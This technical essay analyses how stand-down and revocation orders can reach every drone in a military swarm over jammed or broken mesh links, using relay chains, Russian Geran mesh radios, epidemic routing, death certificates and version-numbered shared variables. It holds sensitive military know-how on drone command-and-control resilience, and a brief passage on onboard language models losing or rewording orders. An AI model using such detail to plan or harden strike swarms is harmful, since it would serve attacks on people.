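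The formula assumes that losses are independent, but in-flight measurements suggest otherwise. *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026) describes a flight in which a drone combined private cellular, satellite and aerial mesh links. The data rate swung between almost nothing and about 35 megabits per second, largely depending on whether the mesh link was available. If a link is down for ten seconds, three tries within one of those seconds will all fail. Drones should therefore spread their repeats over a longer period than the breaks usually last.

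The same flight shows another way an order can arrive late. The software delivered data strictly in sequence, so when one packet took a slow path, packets that had already arrived had to wait for it. A stand-down order could therefore get stuck behind an old picture unless it had its own queue. McManus and colleagues' C2Stack software manages traffic by priority.

Few published tests report delivery rates over several airborne hops. Most flight tests measure how much data a link can carry, which matters for video but not much for a message of a few hundred bytes. *Dynamic Routing for Flying Ad Hoc Networks* (2014) recorded the share of packets lost every second as a drone flew between two points 450 m apart, but only over a single link between the drone and the ground. The loss per hop in a military swarm is an assumption, and the table shows how much delivery depends on it.

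### What relaying costs

Radios on one channel have to take turns, so each hop uses more airtime. A 4-megabit-per-second video stream that crosses three hops takes up about 12 megabits per second of capacity. Relaying an order takes far less capacity. If 40 drones each transmit a 200-byte order once, they send 64,000 bits in total, as much as the video stream sends over one hop in 16 milliseconds.

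Crowding becomes a problem when all the drones send video or position reports at once. *Traffic Simulation in Ad Hoc Network of Flying UAVs* (2026), which modelled 20 drones, found that packet loss rose when the drones spread over a larger area, because messages needed more hops. Loss also rose when more drones flew in the same area. Adding drones therefore makes a path more likely to exist, but each hop on it less reliable.

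Each hop also adds delay, which can vary between identical machines. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports broadcast times from a flight of eight vehicles with low-power mesh radios. The average times were similar, but two vehicles' times varied noticeably more than the rest. Delay is a serious problem for a pilot steering by video, but usually not for an order to stop attacking. Mark Hay, who runs the defence company Melrose Networks, says in the Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'* that the Chinese mesh radio on Russian drones supports up to 63 hops, though in practice delay and falling data rates limit the chain. If each hop took 50 milliseconds, an order would cross all 63 in about three seconds. Message loss is a bigger obstacle. If each hop lost 10% of messages, an order sent once would have about one chance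 in 800 of getting through, while three tries per hop would raise that to 94%.

Relaying also makes drones easier to detect, because a drone that passes on other drones' traffic transmits more often. A flood makes every connected drone transmit within a short time, so a commander who has ordered radio silence may have to break it across the whole swarm to cancel an attack. UA.News' *„Shahedy” nie działają w sieci Kyivstar* reports that hundreds of monitoring points run by various Ukrainian services record radio signals from Shaheds in flight, according to Beskrestnov, the adviser to Ukraine's president.

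The chain also breaks if a relay is lost. With three relays, each with an 80% chance of still flying, the chain is intact about half the time. Flying the relays in pairs, with each able to reach both members of the next pair, raises this to 88%. Michael Bohnert, a researcher at RAND, described this kind of arrangement to the Kyiv Independent as three or four lines side by side that can pass messages back and forth "almost like a checkerboard". Pairing needs twice as many relay drones, and it helps less if an enemy shoots down every drone in one place.

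### Relay drones and swarms that repair their network

Some swarms relay orders through whichever drones are in the right place, and others assign drones to the job. A single relay midway between two drones can double the distance over which they can communicate. *A Networked Multi-Agent System for Mobile Wireless Infrastructure on Demand* (2023) tested an assigned relay outdoors with three drones. One stayed put while another flew further and further away and sent information back, and the third repositioned itself to keep the two connected. The test was small, on a site that the researchers mapped in 50-metre squares.

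A relay drone can also be connected to its operator by cable. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers have reportedly introduced small fibre-optic drones that act as repeaters for other strike and reconnaissance drones, extending their range to as much as 60 km. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, but it can still disrupt the radio link from the repeater to the other drones.

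A swarm without spare relays can repair a break in its network by moving drones closer together. Suppose the loss of a relay leaves two groups 3 km apart, with a radio range of 2 km. If the nearest drone on each side flies 500 m towards the other at 30 metres per second, the groups regain contact after about 17 seconds. But neither group can get the other's position by radio, and a drone that moves may go out of range of its own neighbours.

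In *Coverage-Preserving Self-Healing in Partially Observable 3D UAV Swarm Networks* (2026), Jiao, Li and colleagues use a ground station to help a damaged swarm reconnect. Any drone that loses a neighbour reports the neighbour's number, but not its own position, in case an enemy is listening. Starting from these reports, the ground station works outwards over its last map of the network, counting as destroyed any neighbour of a destroyed drone that has not sent a report. It then adjusts a neural network to the damage and sends the settings to the surviving drones, and each calculates its own move. The calculation weighs the longest and average distances flown against the need to keep the drones apart, because a swarm that only tries to reconnect tends to bunch up and stop covering its area. The researchers tested the method on 8,000 simulated cases of swarms broken into separate groups and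 reported that it restored connections well compared with six other methods.

The method assumes that every surviving drone can still reach the ground station over a separate low-rate link, even when it cannot reach the other drones. If so, a stand-down order could go over that link without any repair to the network between drones. If that link were down too, the rule that a silent drone has been destroyed would be dangerous, because the ground station would count a drone as destroyed while it was still flying, perhaps with permission to strike.

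Swarms that repair themselves without a ground station face a harder task. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) simulates 34 drones refilling a formation after losing between 10% and 75% of them, at random or by region. In some runs, ten spare drones fly along to fill gaps. At the hardest setting, half of all messages are lost and the radio range would be 2.5 m for a drone with a radius of 0.25 m. These distances are typical of a drone light show, so the simulation is more relevant to how a swarm can reorganise than to how a military swarm would find its missing half several kilometres away.

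### Mesh radios on Russian long-range drones

Russia has made the largest known use of relaying between drones in combat. The first Gerans, the Russian version of the Iranian Shahed, flew a programmed route with no link to an operator, so nobody could recall them after launch. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, Russia began fitting them with the XK-F358, a mesh radio from the Chinese firm Xingkai Tech, in the summer of 2025. By early 2026 all series of the Geran were part of the network. Operators in Russia could watch live video, choose targets and redirect a drone in flight, while some Gerans flew in circles to relay the signal. An operator could, in principle, also call off an attack, but the published accounts concern operators who used the link to find and hit targets.

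Ukraine has recovered the radios from wrecks, and TechRadar's *Chinese-made mesh modems are giving Russian drones longer-range control over Ukraine* describes how the Russian outlet The Insider traced one of them to Xingkai through an investigator who posed as a Russian military supplier. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) puts the price at about $7,000 per radio, the output at 10 to 20 watts per channel and the range of a link at 100 km or more. According to Haladei's *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control* (2025), Beskrestnov reported in November 2025 that modems for other frequency bands had also been captured, so a jammer has more frequencies to cover.

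The network's reach is less certain, and many of the figures come from Beskrestnov. DonanımHaber's *Rusya, mesh ağlarla Ukrayna'nın derinliklerine uzanan bir dron ağı kurdu*, citing him in April 2026, reported that a chain usually has two or three intermediate links, and that relay drones fly at about 2,200 m and reach up to 220 km if they have long-range antennas. That range is plausible as an upper limit, because the distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the square root of the height in metres. A relay at 2,200 m can therefore reach the ground about 190 km away, and an antenna on a 40-metre mast adds another 26 km. An attack drone at 100 m needs the relay because its own horizon is only about 41 km away.

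The Kyiv think tank KI Insights estimated in a study that operators can control drones and receive video up to about 150 to 175 km away, roughly twice the distance of a year earlier, according to dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km*. Three hops of 100 km would reach 300 km, so either the usual hop is much shorter than the best case or the drones rarely line up well. By April 2026 the range included Kyiv, Poltava, Dnipro and Odesa, according to Beskrestnov in NV's *Ukraine warns of Russian drones using relay networks for long-range attacks*.

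Long links make a mesh hard to break up. Euromaidan Press' *For first time, Russia merged two separate drone types* reports Beskrestnov's claim that the network would still relay after losing 80% of its drones. In the 40-drone example, that loss would leave eight drones with about one neighbour each, and the network would fall apart. But at a range of 100 km, randomly placed drones need only about one per 7,000 km² to reach the threshold of 4.5 neighbours each on average. The claim is therefore plausible for a large raid with long-range radios, but much less so for a small swarm with short-range radios. CSIS likewise found that the network's effectiveness depended on having enough drones nearby.

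The effect of shooting down a drone also depends on which one it is. Beskrestnov reported the first case of Russia controlling Molniyas, a smaller type of attack drone, through a Gerbera, a cheap foam decoy with a mesh radio. A licensing restriction had previously kept the two from connecting. He advised air defenders: "If anything, we drop the Gerbera, and the Molniyas fall on their own". That may be right for drones flown by hand, but a drone that could finish its attack alone would keep flying and could no longer receive a stand-down order through the Gerbera.

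An attack drone most needs a relay at the end of its flight, when it is lowest. On 29 September 2026 Russia released video of a jet-powered Geran-5 hitting a business centre in Kyiv. Beskrestnov told the Kyiv Independent that a second drone had circled almost 3 km above the site, relaying the signal and filming. He also believes Russia has hidden one to three relays on the ground in the city. Hay considered this technically possible, but nobody has publicly shown one.

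Ukraine responded with jamming aimed at the mesh. In November 2026 *Украйна с ново решение*, a Bulgarian news report citing Beskrestnov, reported that Ukraine had installed hundreds of antenna and jamming sites across Kyiv within weeks, and that Russia was said to have paused its attacks to upgrade the drones. The jammers work best near the target, where the drones fly low and close to them.

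## Passing an order on at chance meetings

When jamming, terrain or distance splits a swarm into islands, a flood stops at the edge of the island where it began. The order can still go further if a drone stores it while no link exists and hands it over when one appears, a method engineers call store-carry-forward. In the valley example, B could receive the stand-down order, continue its search and pass the order to E when they come within range near the end of the ridge some minutes later.

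Delay-tolerant networking is the study of networks that work this way. *Efficient Routing in Intermittently Connected Mobile Networks* (Spyropoulos, Psounis and Raghavendra, 2008) lists networks of wildlife-tracking sensors, vehicles and military units as examples that have no complete path from sender to receiver most of the time.

### Meeting, comparing lists and copying

The standard method is epidemic routing, which Vahdat and Becker adapted from a database technique for use with moving radios in *Epidemic Routing for Partially-Connected Ad Hoc Networks* (2000). In the database technique, computers that hold copies of the same records can keep them consistent by pairing up at random and comparing their copies.

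Each radio stores the messages it has created and those it is carrying for others, along with a list of their identifying numbers. Suppose that B carries messages 1, 2 and 5, and E carries 1 and 3. When they come into range, the drone with the lower identifying number of its own starts. If that is B, it sends E its list. E requests 2 and 5, which it lacks, and B sends them. E then sends B its list, and B requests and receives message 3. If message 5 is the stand-down order, E now has it and will offer it to D and every other drone it meets.

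Vahdat and Becker designed the method to deliver each message to one recipient, with the others as carriers. They noted that it could easily be extended to messages for everyone, but several of their rules need changing for orders. To save effort, two radios that have just compared lists do not compare them again for a set period. If B received the stand-down order a minute after comparing lists with E, that rule could keep B from passing it to E, so a new order should cancel the waiting period. Radios may also refuse to carry messages, for example because they are too large, but drones should have to carry every order.

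Vahdat and Becker also suggested shortening the lists with a Bloom filter, a compact summary that occasionally reports a missing item as present. A drone could then wrongly conclude that its neighbour already had an order and not send it. Exact lists are safer for orders, but transmitting the order at every meeting without lists is better still, since repeating a 200-byte message uses almost no bandwidth. An outdated permission spreads just as efficiently as the order that withdrew it, so drones also need a rule for choosing between them.

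### How long an order takes to spread

An order passed on at every meeting spreads like an infection, and *Performance Modeling of Epidemic Routing* (Zhang, Neglia and colleagues, 2005) models it that way. The simplest model assumes that each pair of drones meets at random moments, at an average rate $b$, and that every meeting lasts long enough to copy the order.

If $i$ of the $N$ drones have the order, there are $i(N-i)$ pairs in which one drone has it and the other does not. The next drone therefore receives it after an average of $1/(b\,i(N-i))$. Adding up these waits, from one informed drone to all but one, gives the mean time to inform the whole swarm:

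$$T_{\text{all}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{1}{b\,i\,(N-i)} = \frac{2}{bN}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

The second form follows because $\frac{1}{i(N-i)}$ equals $\frac1N\left(\frac1i+\frac{1}{N-i}\right)$, and both parts add up to the same series.

Suppose that jamming has cut the radio range in the 40-drone example from 2 km to about 220 m. The drones fly at 30 metres per second in random directions, so their average relative speed is about 38 metres per second. Relative to another drone, each drone's radio range therefore sweeps a strip 440 m wide and 2.3 km long every minute. That is about 1 km², or 1% of the square, so any given pair meets about once every 100 minutes.

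With $b$ at 0.01 per minute, informing all 40 drones takes about 21 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 minutes.

If the order concerns only one drone, that drone is equally likely to be the second to receive it, the last, or anywhere in between. Averaged over these positions, the time for the order to reach it is $\frac{N}{2(N-1)}\,T_{\text{all}}$, or about 11 minutes.

A smooth approximation shows how the number of informed drones grows. It treats that number as a continuous quantity $i(t)$ that rises at the rate $b\,i(N-i)$, which gives

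$$i(t) = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-bNt}}$$

In the example, that gives about 6 informed drones at minute 5, 23 at minute 10 and 36 at minute 15. Exact models become impractical to solve for large networks, according to another version of *Performance Modeling of Epidemic Routing*, but smooth equations take no more work to solve as the number of drones grows.

The order spreads slowly at the start and at the end. The first hand-over takes about 2.6 minutes on average, because only one drone has the order. When half the swarm has it, the next drone receives it within about 15 seconds. The last drone again takes about 2.6 minutes, because it can receive the order only through its own meetings. At minute 15, when a permission issued at minute 0 would run out, about four drones would still not have received the stand-down order.

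An operator can shorten the slow start by reaching several drones at once. If five drones receive the order at minute 0, the mean time falls from 21 to about 16 minutes.

### Checking the formula against a simulation

Vahdat and Becker simulated 50 radios moving around a field of 1,500 m by 300 m. Each radio repeatedly picked a random point and travelled there at a random speed of up to 20 m/s. Over the first 33 minutes, 45 of the radios sent a total of 1,980 one-kilobyte messages, each addressed to one other radio. For comparison, they quoted results for a conventional routing protocol, which delivers a message only if a complete path exists from sender to recipient.

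| Radio range | Delivered by epidemic routing | Average delay | Delivered by conventional routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 100% | 0.2 seconds | 98.2% |
| 100 m | 100% | 12.8 seconds | 34.3% |
| 50 m | 100% | 153 seconds | 0.9% |
| 25 m | 100% | 619 seconds | 0% |
| 10 m | 89.9% | 12.5 hours | 0% |

The conventional figures came from an earlier study with heavier traffic, so the comparison is not entirely fair, as Vahdat and Becker acknowledged. The paper's text gives an average delay of 112 seconds at 50 m, but its table gives 153. Either way, carrying messages delivered them when a complete path almost never existed.

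With the meeting rate estimated in the same way as for the 40 drones, the formula predicts an average delay of about half a minute at a range of 50 m and about a minute at 25 m. The simulated delays were roughly four times as long at 50 m and ten times as long at 25 m.

The routes that messages took match the formula better. If meetings are random, each newly informed radio is equally likely to have received the message from any of those that already had it. With 50 radios, a message should then be passed on 3.6 times on average to reach its recipient. In the simulation, the average was between 3.3 and 3.7 at ranges of 50 m and below. This suggests that messages passed between more or less random pairs, but that useful meetings happened less often than the geometry implies.

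Slow radios may be part of the reason. A radio given a speed close to zero takes so long to reach its next point that the share of slow radios grows over time. Fixed-wing drones cannot fly that slowly, so a real swarm might do better. Short meetings may matter too. At a range of 220 m, two drones in the 40-drone example typically stay in contact for about 9 seconds. If each sends a Hello every two seconds, they could need several of those seconds to confirm that the link works in both directions.

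The formula is better for comparing options than for setting a deadline, because if a real swarm fell short by the smaller margin, the order would take more than an hour to reach every drone instead of 21 minutes.

### When meetings are not random

Drones that divide up an area tend not to meet at random. With home territories like those in Liu and Zhang's method, each drone mostly meets its neighbours. Suppose 40 drones search side by side in long strips, and each pair of neighbours meets every five minutes. Each drone then has about as many meetings as in the random case, but an order given to the drone at one end has to cross 39 boundaries in turn and takes more than three hours to reach the other end. Giving the order to a drone in the middle would roughly halve the time.

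The formula requires every pair of drones to have some chance of meeting, but some groups never meet. If a ridge keeps two groups apart for the whole mission, the mean time for an order to reach both is infinite. If a single drone occasionally crosses between them, the wait for that crossing determines how long the order takes, however quickly it spreads within each group.

Losing drones also slows the spread, because fewer are left to carry the order. At the same meeting rate, an order takes about 35 minutes to reach 20 drones, compared with 21 minutes for 40. Losses matter most early on, when few drones have the order. If drones last an hour on average before being shot down or running out of power, there is about a 4% chance that the only drone with the order will be lost before its first meeting, and the order with it.

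Two drones that are both keeping radio silence can pass 100 m apart without exchanging anything. If the drones in the example stayed silent at nine meetings out of ten, useful meetings would be a tenth as frequent, and the 21 minutes would become about three and a half hours. One compromise is for uninformed drones to listen while those carrying a new order broadcast it at intervals. Only the carriers then give away their positions, although by the end nearly the whole swarm is carrying the order. Kinsler and colleagues described this dilemma.

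### Limiting the number of copies

Copying every message to every drone uses up memory and airtime, so researchers have tried to use fewer copies. Vahdat and Becker limited how many times a message could pass from one device to the next. At a range of 50 m, a limit of four made little difference. With a limit of three, every message still arrived, but the average delay rose by a third.

Spyropoulos and colleagues instead limited the number of copies. In their simplest scheme, the sender's message spreads to a fixed number of carriers, and each then holds its copy until it meets the recipient. The formula gives a rough estimate that limiting an order for one drone in the example to at most 10 carriers raises its average delivery time from 11 minutes to about 15. That delay is reasonable for a photograph. A stand-down order is for every drone, so carriers have no reason to stop copying it and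 wait for a particular recipient.

A shortage of memory does more damage. Vahdat and Becker's radios deleted their oldest messages first when they ran out of space. With room for 200 messages each, about a tenth of the total, they still delivered 99.6%. With room for 50 they delivered 79.7%, and with room for 10 only 29.3%. As the room shrank from 200 messages to 10, the average delay of the messages that arrived fell from 152 to 99 seconds, because only the quickest deliveries arrived before the radios deleted the other copies.

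Deleting the oldest message first is a bad rule for orders, since a stand-down order issued early in a mission may still apply at the end. An order takes up far less memory than a picture, so a drone can keep every order of the mission in separate memory that other traffic cannot fill. When a meeting lasts only a few seconds, it matters which messages are sent first. *Urgent message dissemination with differentiation in intermittently connected networks* (Asplund and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2015) studies how to pick out urgent messages and spread them before others.

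### Sending a courier

A commander who cannot wait for chance meetings can send a drone to deliver the order. This works better if the locations of the islands are known. In the 40-drone example, a courier flying at 30 metres per second gets from the centre of the square to a corner in about four minutes. If the locations are unknown and the courier's radio reaches 220 m, it needs more than two hours to sweep the whole square. Chance meetings would probably be faster, though drones that the courier meets on the way can also pass the order on.

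*SwarmUpdate* (Geng, Givigi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a drone to deliver software updates to a swarm. In its example, a swarm patrolling remote mountains can no longer interpret its camera pictures after unexpected snow. A few drones carry new pictures back to headquarters, which retrains the software and sends out an "Updater" drone with the new version. The Updater announces its arrival, and the drones pass the announcement on. The leader of each sub-swarm flies to the Updater, receives the file in pieces, confirming each one, and flies back to distribute the file to its followers.

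Geng and colleagues compared this leader-based method with gossip, in which every robot that had the complete update rebroadcast it to its neighbours. They simulated between 20 and 500 robots with a radio range of 3 m. Half the robots needed the update, up to 75% of packets were lost, and they ran each setting ten times. With 500 robots, the leader-based method finished 47.7% sooner than gossip on average.

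This is weak evidence against using gossip to pass on orders. The update was a file of about 3 megabytes, which took 24 seconds to transmit once at the simulated speed, so needless repeats wasted a lot of time. A 200-byte order would take less than 2 milliseconds. Leaders would also have to fly to the courier and back before their followers received the order. The simulated robots gathered in clusters around an Updater that stayed in one place, so the experiment was closer to distributing a large file through a crowd than to finding scattered islands of drones.

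The rules for missing drones would also need to change. If a follower does not respond, its leader removes it from the list and the update continues without it. If a leader loses contact with the Updater partway through, it aborts the update and tells the others to do the same. This is sensible for an update because half-installed software is dangerous. But drones that have a stand-down order should obey it at once, and the commander most needs to know about the follower that did not respond.

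In the gossip version, the simulation counted the update as finished when no robot had asked for a packet for two seconds. Over poor links, silence can also mean that requests were lost. Rantanen, Modares and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of the Asynchronous Consensus Based Bundle Algorithm in Lossy Network Environments*, found this problem in drones that shared out tasks by auction. The drones took silence as agreement when messages had been lost.

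### Sharing data in the Naval Postgraduate School's swarm

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, launched, flew and landed 50 fixed-wing drones autonomously (Chung, Clement and colleagues, *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, 2016). *Consensus-based data sharing for large-scale aerial swarm coordination in lossy communications environments* (Davis, Chung and colleagues, 2016) then presented two ways for every drone in such a swarm to obtain a piece of data from every other. The school's researchers tested both in simulation and in flight.

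In both the "lazy" and "eager" versions, a drone keeps requesting whatever data it is missing. In the lazy version, only the drone that produced the data replies. In the eager version, any drone that has a copy replies, so data can travel through intermediaries.

In simulations reported in *Adaptive Data Sharing Algorithm for Aerial Swarm Coordination in Heterogeneous Network Environments* (Zhang, Zhang and Yi, 2019), the eager version finished slightly sooner than the lazy version but sent far more data when 25% or 50% of packets were lost. At losses of 75% and 90%, the eager version finished sooner and sent less data in total, because the lazy version had to keep repeating requests for so long.

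Zhang, Zhang and Yi then ran simulations, including one that resembles two islands meeting. Two groups of five drones flew towards each other, with good links inside each group and losses of more than 70% between them. The lazy version needed an average of 1,130 rounds of communication before every drone had all the data, and the eager version needed 159. The lazy version was slower because each drone had to get a reply across the gap from each of the five drones on the other side. In the eager version, a group needed only one successful reply to get a piece of data from the other side, and could then share it over its good links.

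Drones should therefore pass on orders eagerly, whoever issued them. But the method of asking for missing data does not carry over directly to orders. Each drone in these experiments had a list of the swarm's members, so it knew whose data it lacked. A drone that has not heard about a stand-down order has no reason to ask for it. Epidemic routing avoids this problem because drones exchange lists of the messages they hold. Numbering orders in sequence would also help, since a drone that held orders 6 and 8 would know to ask for 7, though it would not notice if it lacked the newest order.

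### When software filters the gossip

Some new designs let software decide which messages to pass on. In *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms*, Iannoli, Trotta and colleagues (2026) put a small language model on each of ten simulated drones. The models chose actions such as where to fly and when to land as the drones searched an area of 200 m by 400 m for moving survivors. The researchers tried three ways of sharing information and ran each 20 times with 5, 10 and 20 survivors.

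When the drones forwarded everything, they completed between 70% and 85% of missions. Most failed runs reached the final phase, but some drones did not land or switch off their motors. Iannoli and colleagues suspect that the models lost track of these steps among the messages. When each model decided what to forward, no mission succeeded. The models made more than a thousand forwarding decisions per run, and in a typical run only four of the ten drones became ready to start.

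The proposed method uses a fixed rule to decide what to forward. It completed every mission and cut the data sent from 6–7 megabytes to less than half a megabyte. A simple program without a language model also completed every mission, but it counted many survivors twice.

The rule works as follows. The drone turns each piece of information into a short text note with a category, such as route control. Before forwarding a note to a neighbour, it compares the note with those of the same category that the neighbour has sent it. A text-encoding program scores how similar two notes are, with $s$ running from 0 to 1. The novelty of the new note, compared with one that is $a$ seconds old, is

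$$1 - s\left(1-\frac{a}{900}\right)$$

with the bracket set to zero after 900 seconds. The lowest score across all the earlier notes counts. Below 0.15, the drone does not send the note to that neighbour. Between 0.15 and 0.66, the language model writes a shorter version and the drone sends that. From 0.66 upwards, the drone sends the whole note.

An order treated like any other note could be lost in this system. Suppose B tells C that the strike on the tower is approved, and a minute later C receives word that it is not approved. C would withhold the new note from B if the encoder scored the two as more than about 91% similar. This could happen because text encoders often give a sentence and its negation similar scores. The design reduces this risk by subtracting what notes in a category have in common, but only once the drone holds at least five notes in that category. The risk is also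 brief, because a note more than 135 seconds old cannot block a new one.

The risk that the language model will rewrite an order lasts longer. For almost ten minutes after a similar note, the model may shorten the new one, and a shortened order could lose the word "not" or the boundary of the area it covers.

Two other parts of the design matter more for a swarm that has split up. The drones forward only categories that people chose before the mission, so an order outside those categories would go no further than the first drone. A drone also applies the rule when it creates or receives a note, and considers only the neighbours in range at that moment. As described, it does not offer its stored notes to drones it meets later, so the method spreads news within an island but not from one island to the next.

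A drone can also lose an order after receiving it. Each drone keeps a limited amount of text from each neighbour and deletes the oldest notes when the space is full, but its original mission instructions stay in a fixed memory that the model reads before every decision. If those instructions included permission to strike, and the stand-down order arrived as a note from a neighbour, enough later messages would push out the order and leave the permission in place.

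Iannoli and colleagues built their system for search and rescue. No operator changed the drones' instructions during their experiments, so the results do not show how often an order would be lost. The simplest protection is to keep orders out of the filter and the language model's memory. Ordinary software would store each order word for word, offer it at every meeting and block any attack the order forbids, regardless of the model's output.

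## How a drone decides which order is in force

When some drones carry a permission and others carry its revocation, a drone may receive either one first. If drones obeyed whichever arrived last, a late copy of the permission would override the revocation. Each drone therefore needs rules for deciding which orders are in force, and two drones that hold the same orders should reach the same answer.

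### Why deleting an order is not enough

Suppose that in the valley example the operator issues order 3, which permits a strike on the radio tower for the next hour. All four flying drones have this order, A and B on the operator's side of the ridge and D and E on the far side. At minute 5 the operator issues order 4, which revokes order 3, but only A and B receive it.

If A and B carried out order 4 by deleting order 3 and keeping no record of either, the permission would come back, as the cancelled target did in the auction. When B next met D, B's software would treat order 3 as a message it had missed and request it.

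| Minute | Event | If A and B keep no record | If A and B keep order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A and B receive order 4 | D and E may still strike | D and E may still strike |
| 9 | B meets D | B gets order 3 back, so B, D and E may strike | D receives order 4 and drops order 3, so only E may strike |
| 12 | B meets A, and D meets E | All four may strike | None may strike |

Without a record, the revocation has vanished from the swarm within seven minutes, and nothing on board any drone shows that it ever existed.

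Engineers at Xerox described this problem in the 1980s, in the work behind the list-comparing method that Vahdat and Becker later adapted for radios. Several hundred Xerox servers held copies of a directory of machines and users. In *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance*, first presented in 1987, Demers, Gealy and colleagues (1989) explained that if a server deletes an entry by removing only its own copy, the other servers will "resurrect" it. Their remedy was the death certificate, a timestamped record of the deletion that spreads like any other entry. A server that has both the certificate and an older copy of the entry removes that copy.

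Order 4 can serve as the death certificate for order 3. A drone must store order 4 even if it has never held order 3, because it may meet a drone that still does. Otherwise, a replacement drone that takes off at minute 10 and meets B first would accept the permission from E a few minutes later.

### How long a drone must keep a revocation

Death certificates take up storage, so Demers and colleagues considered when a server could safely discard one. Waiting until every server had received the certificate could take a long time, because at any moment some server was likely to be out of reach for hours or days. In a swarm, one destroyed drone could keep the others from discarding a certificate for the rest of the mission, because they cannot tell a destroyed drone from a silent one.

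A simpler rule was to keep each certificate for a fixed time, such as 30 days, but an older copy of the entry could turn up after that. To reduce this risk without using more storage, Demers and colleagues proposed dormant death certificates. Every server keeps the certificate for a time $\tau_1$. After that, most servers delete it, but $r$ servers chosen at random keep a dormant copy for a further time $\tau_2$. If one of them encounters the old entry, it reactivates the certificate and sends it to the other servers again.

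For $n$ servers and the same storage as a fixed time $\tau$, the dormant copies can last

$$\tau_2 = \frac{(\tau-\tau_1)\,n}{r}$$

With 300 servers, a fixed time of 30 days, $\tau_1$ of 15 days and four dormant copies, that gives 1,125 days, or about three years. There is a small chance of losing all the copies: $2^{-r}$ with $r$ copies, or about 6% with four, over the time it takes half the servers to fail for good.

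The scheme breaks down if certificates take longer than $\tau_1$ to reach every server. Old entries then keep reactivating dormant certificates, and the extra traffic slows the spread further. Demers and colleagues warned of "catastrophic failure" in this case. The same could happen in a jammed swarm. In the 40-drone example, discarding revocations after half an hour would usually work. But if radio silence prevented drones from exchanging data at nine meetings out of ten, most would have discarded the revocation long before the last one received it.

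Drones seldom need to take that risk, because they can store every order for the whole flight. Dormant copies might be more useful between flights, for instance at a ground station that checks drones returning from months in a repair depot with old orders still in memory.

Expiry also makes it easy to calculate how long a drone must keep a revocation. If a permission lasts 15 minutes, a drone can discard the revocation once the permission has expired on every drone, allowing for differences between their clocks. Drones must keep the revocation of a permission with no expiry until the whole swarm has landed and someone has cleared the drones' memory.

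Drones should also keep offering a revocation for as long as they hold it. Demers and colleagues simulated 1,000 servers that stopped spreading a piece of news after a set number of contacts with servers that already had it. Stopping after one such contact left 18% of the servers without the news, and stopping after five left 0.12% without it. Drones that missed a revocation this way would later pass the old permission back to the others. Xerox got news to the servers that had missed it by having servers compare their full records from time to time.

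Reactivating an old certificate with a new timestamp could cancel newer entries, a problem the paper addresses under the heading *Anti-Entropy with Dormant Death Certificates*. Suppose the operator revokes the strike on the tower with order 4 and permits it again with order 9. A drone that later finds a stray copy of order 3 should send order 4 round again. If it gave the revocation a fresh timestamp, the revocation would seem newer than order 9 and cancel it too. The paper therefore gives each certificate two timestamps. The original one never changes and determines which entries the certificate cancels, while the other determines how long it stays active. Drones that pass on an old revocation should likewise keep its original number.

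### Version numbers and VarDis

In the Xerox directory, an entry with a later timestamp always replaced one with an earlier timestamp. This requires clocks that roughly agree. If an operator's clock ran an hour fast, an order from that operator would override every correctly stamped order for the next hour, including a stand-down order. Version numbers remove the need for a clock. The sender adds one to the number for each new order, and a drone follows the order with the higher number.

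VarDis, a protocol designed for drone swarms, works this way. Pell and Willig (2024), in *DCP and VarDis*, describe it as a set of shared variables that every drone can read. Each variable has an identifier, a value and a sequence number, and only the drone that created it may change or delete it. Drones attach changes to the short messages, called beacons, that they already broadcast several times a second to avoid collisions. A drone that receives an update does one of three things:

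- If the number is higher than its own, it stores the new value and repeats it in a set number of its own beacons.
- If the number is the same, it discards the update.
- If the number is lower, it discards the update and broadcasts its own newer value, to correct the sender.

Drones also broadcast summaries that list variables and their current numbers, without the values. A drone that finds a higher number than its own asks its neighbours for the update. This solves a problem from the last section, where a drone that had missed a stand-down order had no reason to ask for it.

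Pell and Willig simulated a line of up to 17 stationary drones, each able to reach only its immediate neighbours. The drone at one end changed a variable every five seconds, and each hop had a 20% loss rate. When the drones used summaries, practically every change reached the far end. Without summaries, and with each drone repeating a change only once, about one change in 405 arrived. If independent losses had been the only cause, about one in 36 would have arrived, and Pell and Willig think collisions between beacons account for such differences. With three repeats, about five in eight changes arrived without summaries.

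In a grid of 81 drones that each updated a variable about every two seconds, with 10% loss per link, an update took just over half a second on average to cross from corner to corner. With heavier traffic, 169 drones and 20% loss, it took more than seven seconds. VarDis delivered a larger share of updates than flooding in every grid except the smallest, where both delivered nearly all.

These results are for a swarm that stays connected. The simulated drones did not move, and no hills or jammers blocked their signals. Pell and Willig also left out what happens when a drone restarts after a crash. If an operator's station restarted and began counting from zero, the drones would treat its new orders as old and rebroadcast the orders the operator was trying to replace.

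Overwriting means that a drone may miss some updates, because a newer value can replace an older one before it arrives. This is an advantage for a drone's position, but it is safe for orders only if each value is complete in itself. Suppose one variable holds "the latest order", and the operator sends "stop attacking" followed by "search area 7". A drone that receives only the second order will search area 7 and carry on attacking. The operator should therefore use one variable for permission to attack and another for the search area. Rules of engagement should be sent as a full set, not as a list of changes to the previous set.

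An operator should also withdraw a permission by overwriting it with "no permission" instead of deleting the variable. Pell and Willig describe no lasting record of deletions. Without one, a drone that deleted the variable could see it in the summary of a neighbour that missed the deletion, and request it again.

### Orders from two command posts

VarDis avoids most numbering conflicts by letting only one drone write to each variable, but two drones can still create variables with the same identifier. Pell and Willig note that some drones located between the two may detect the clash, but the protocol cannot repair it.

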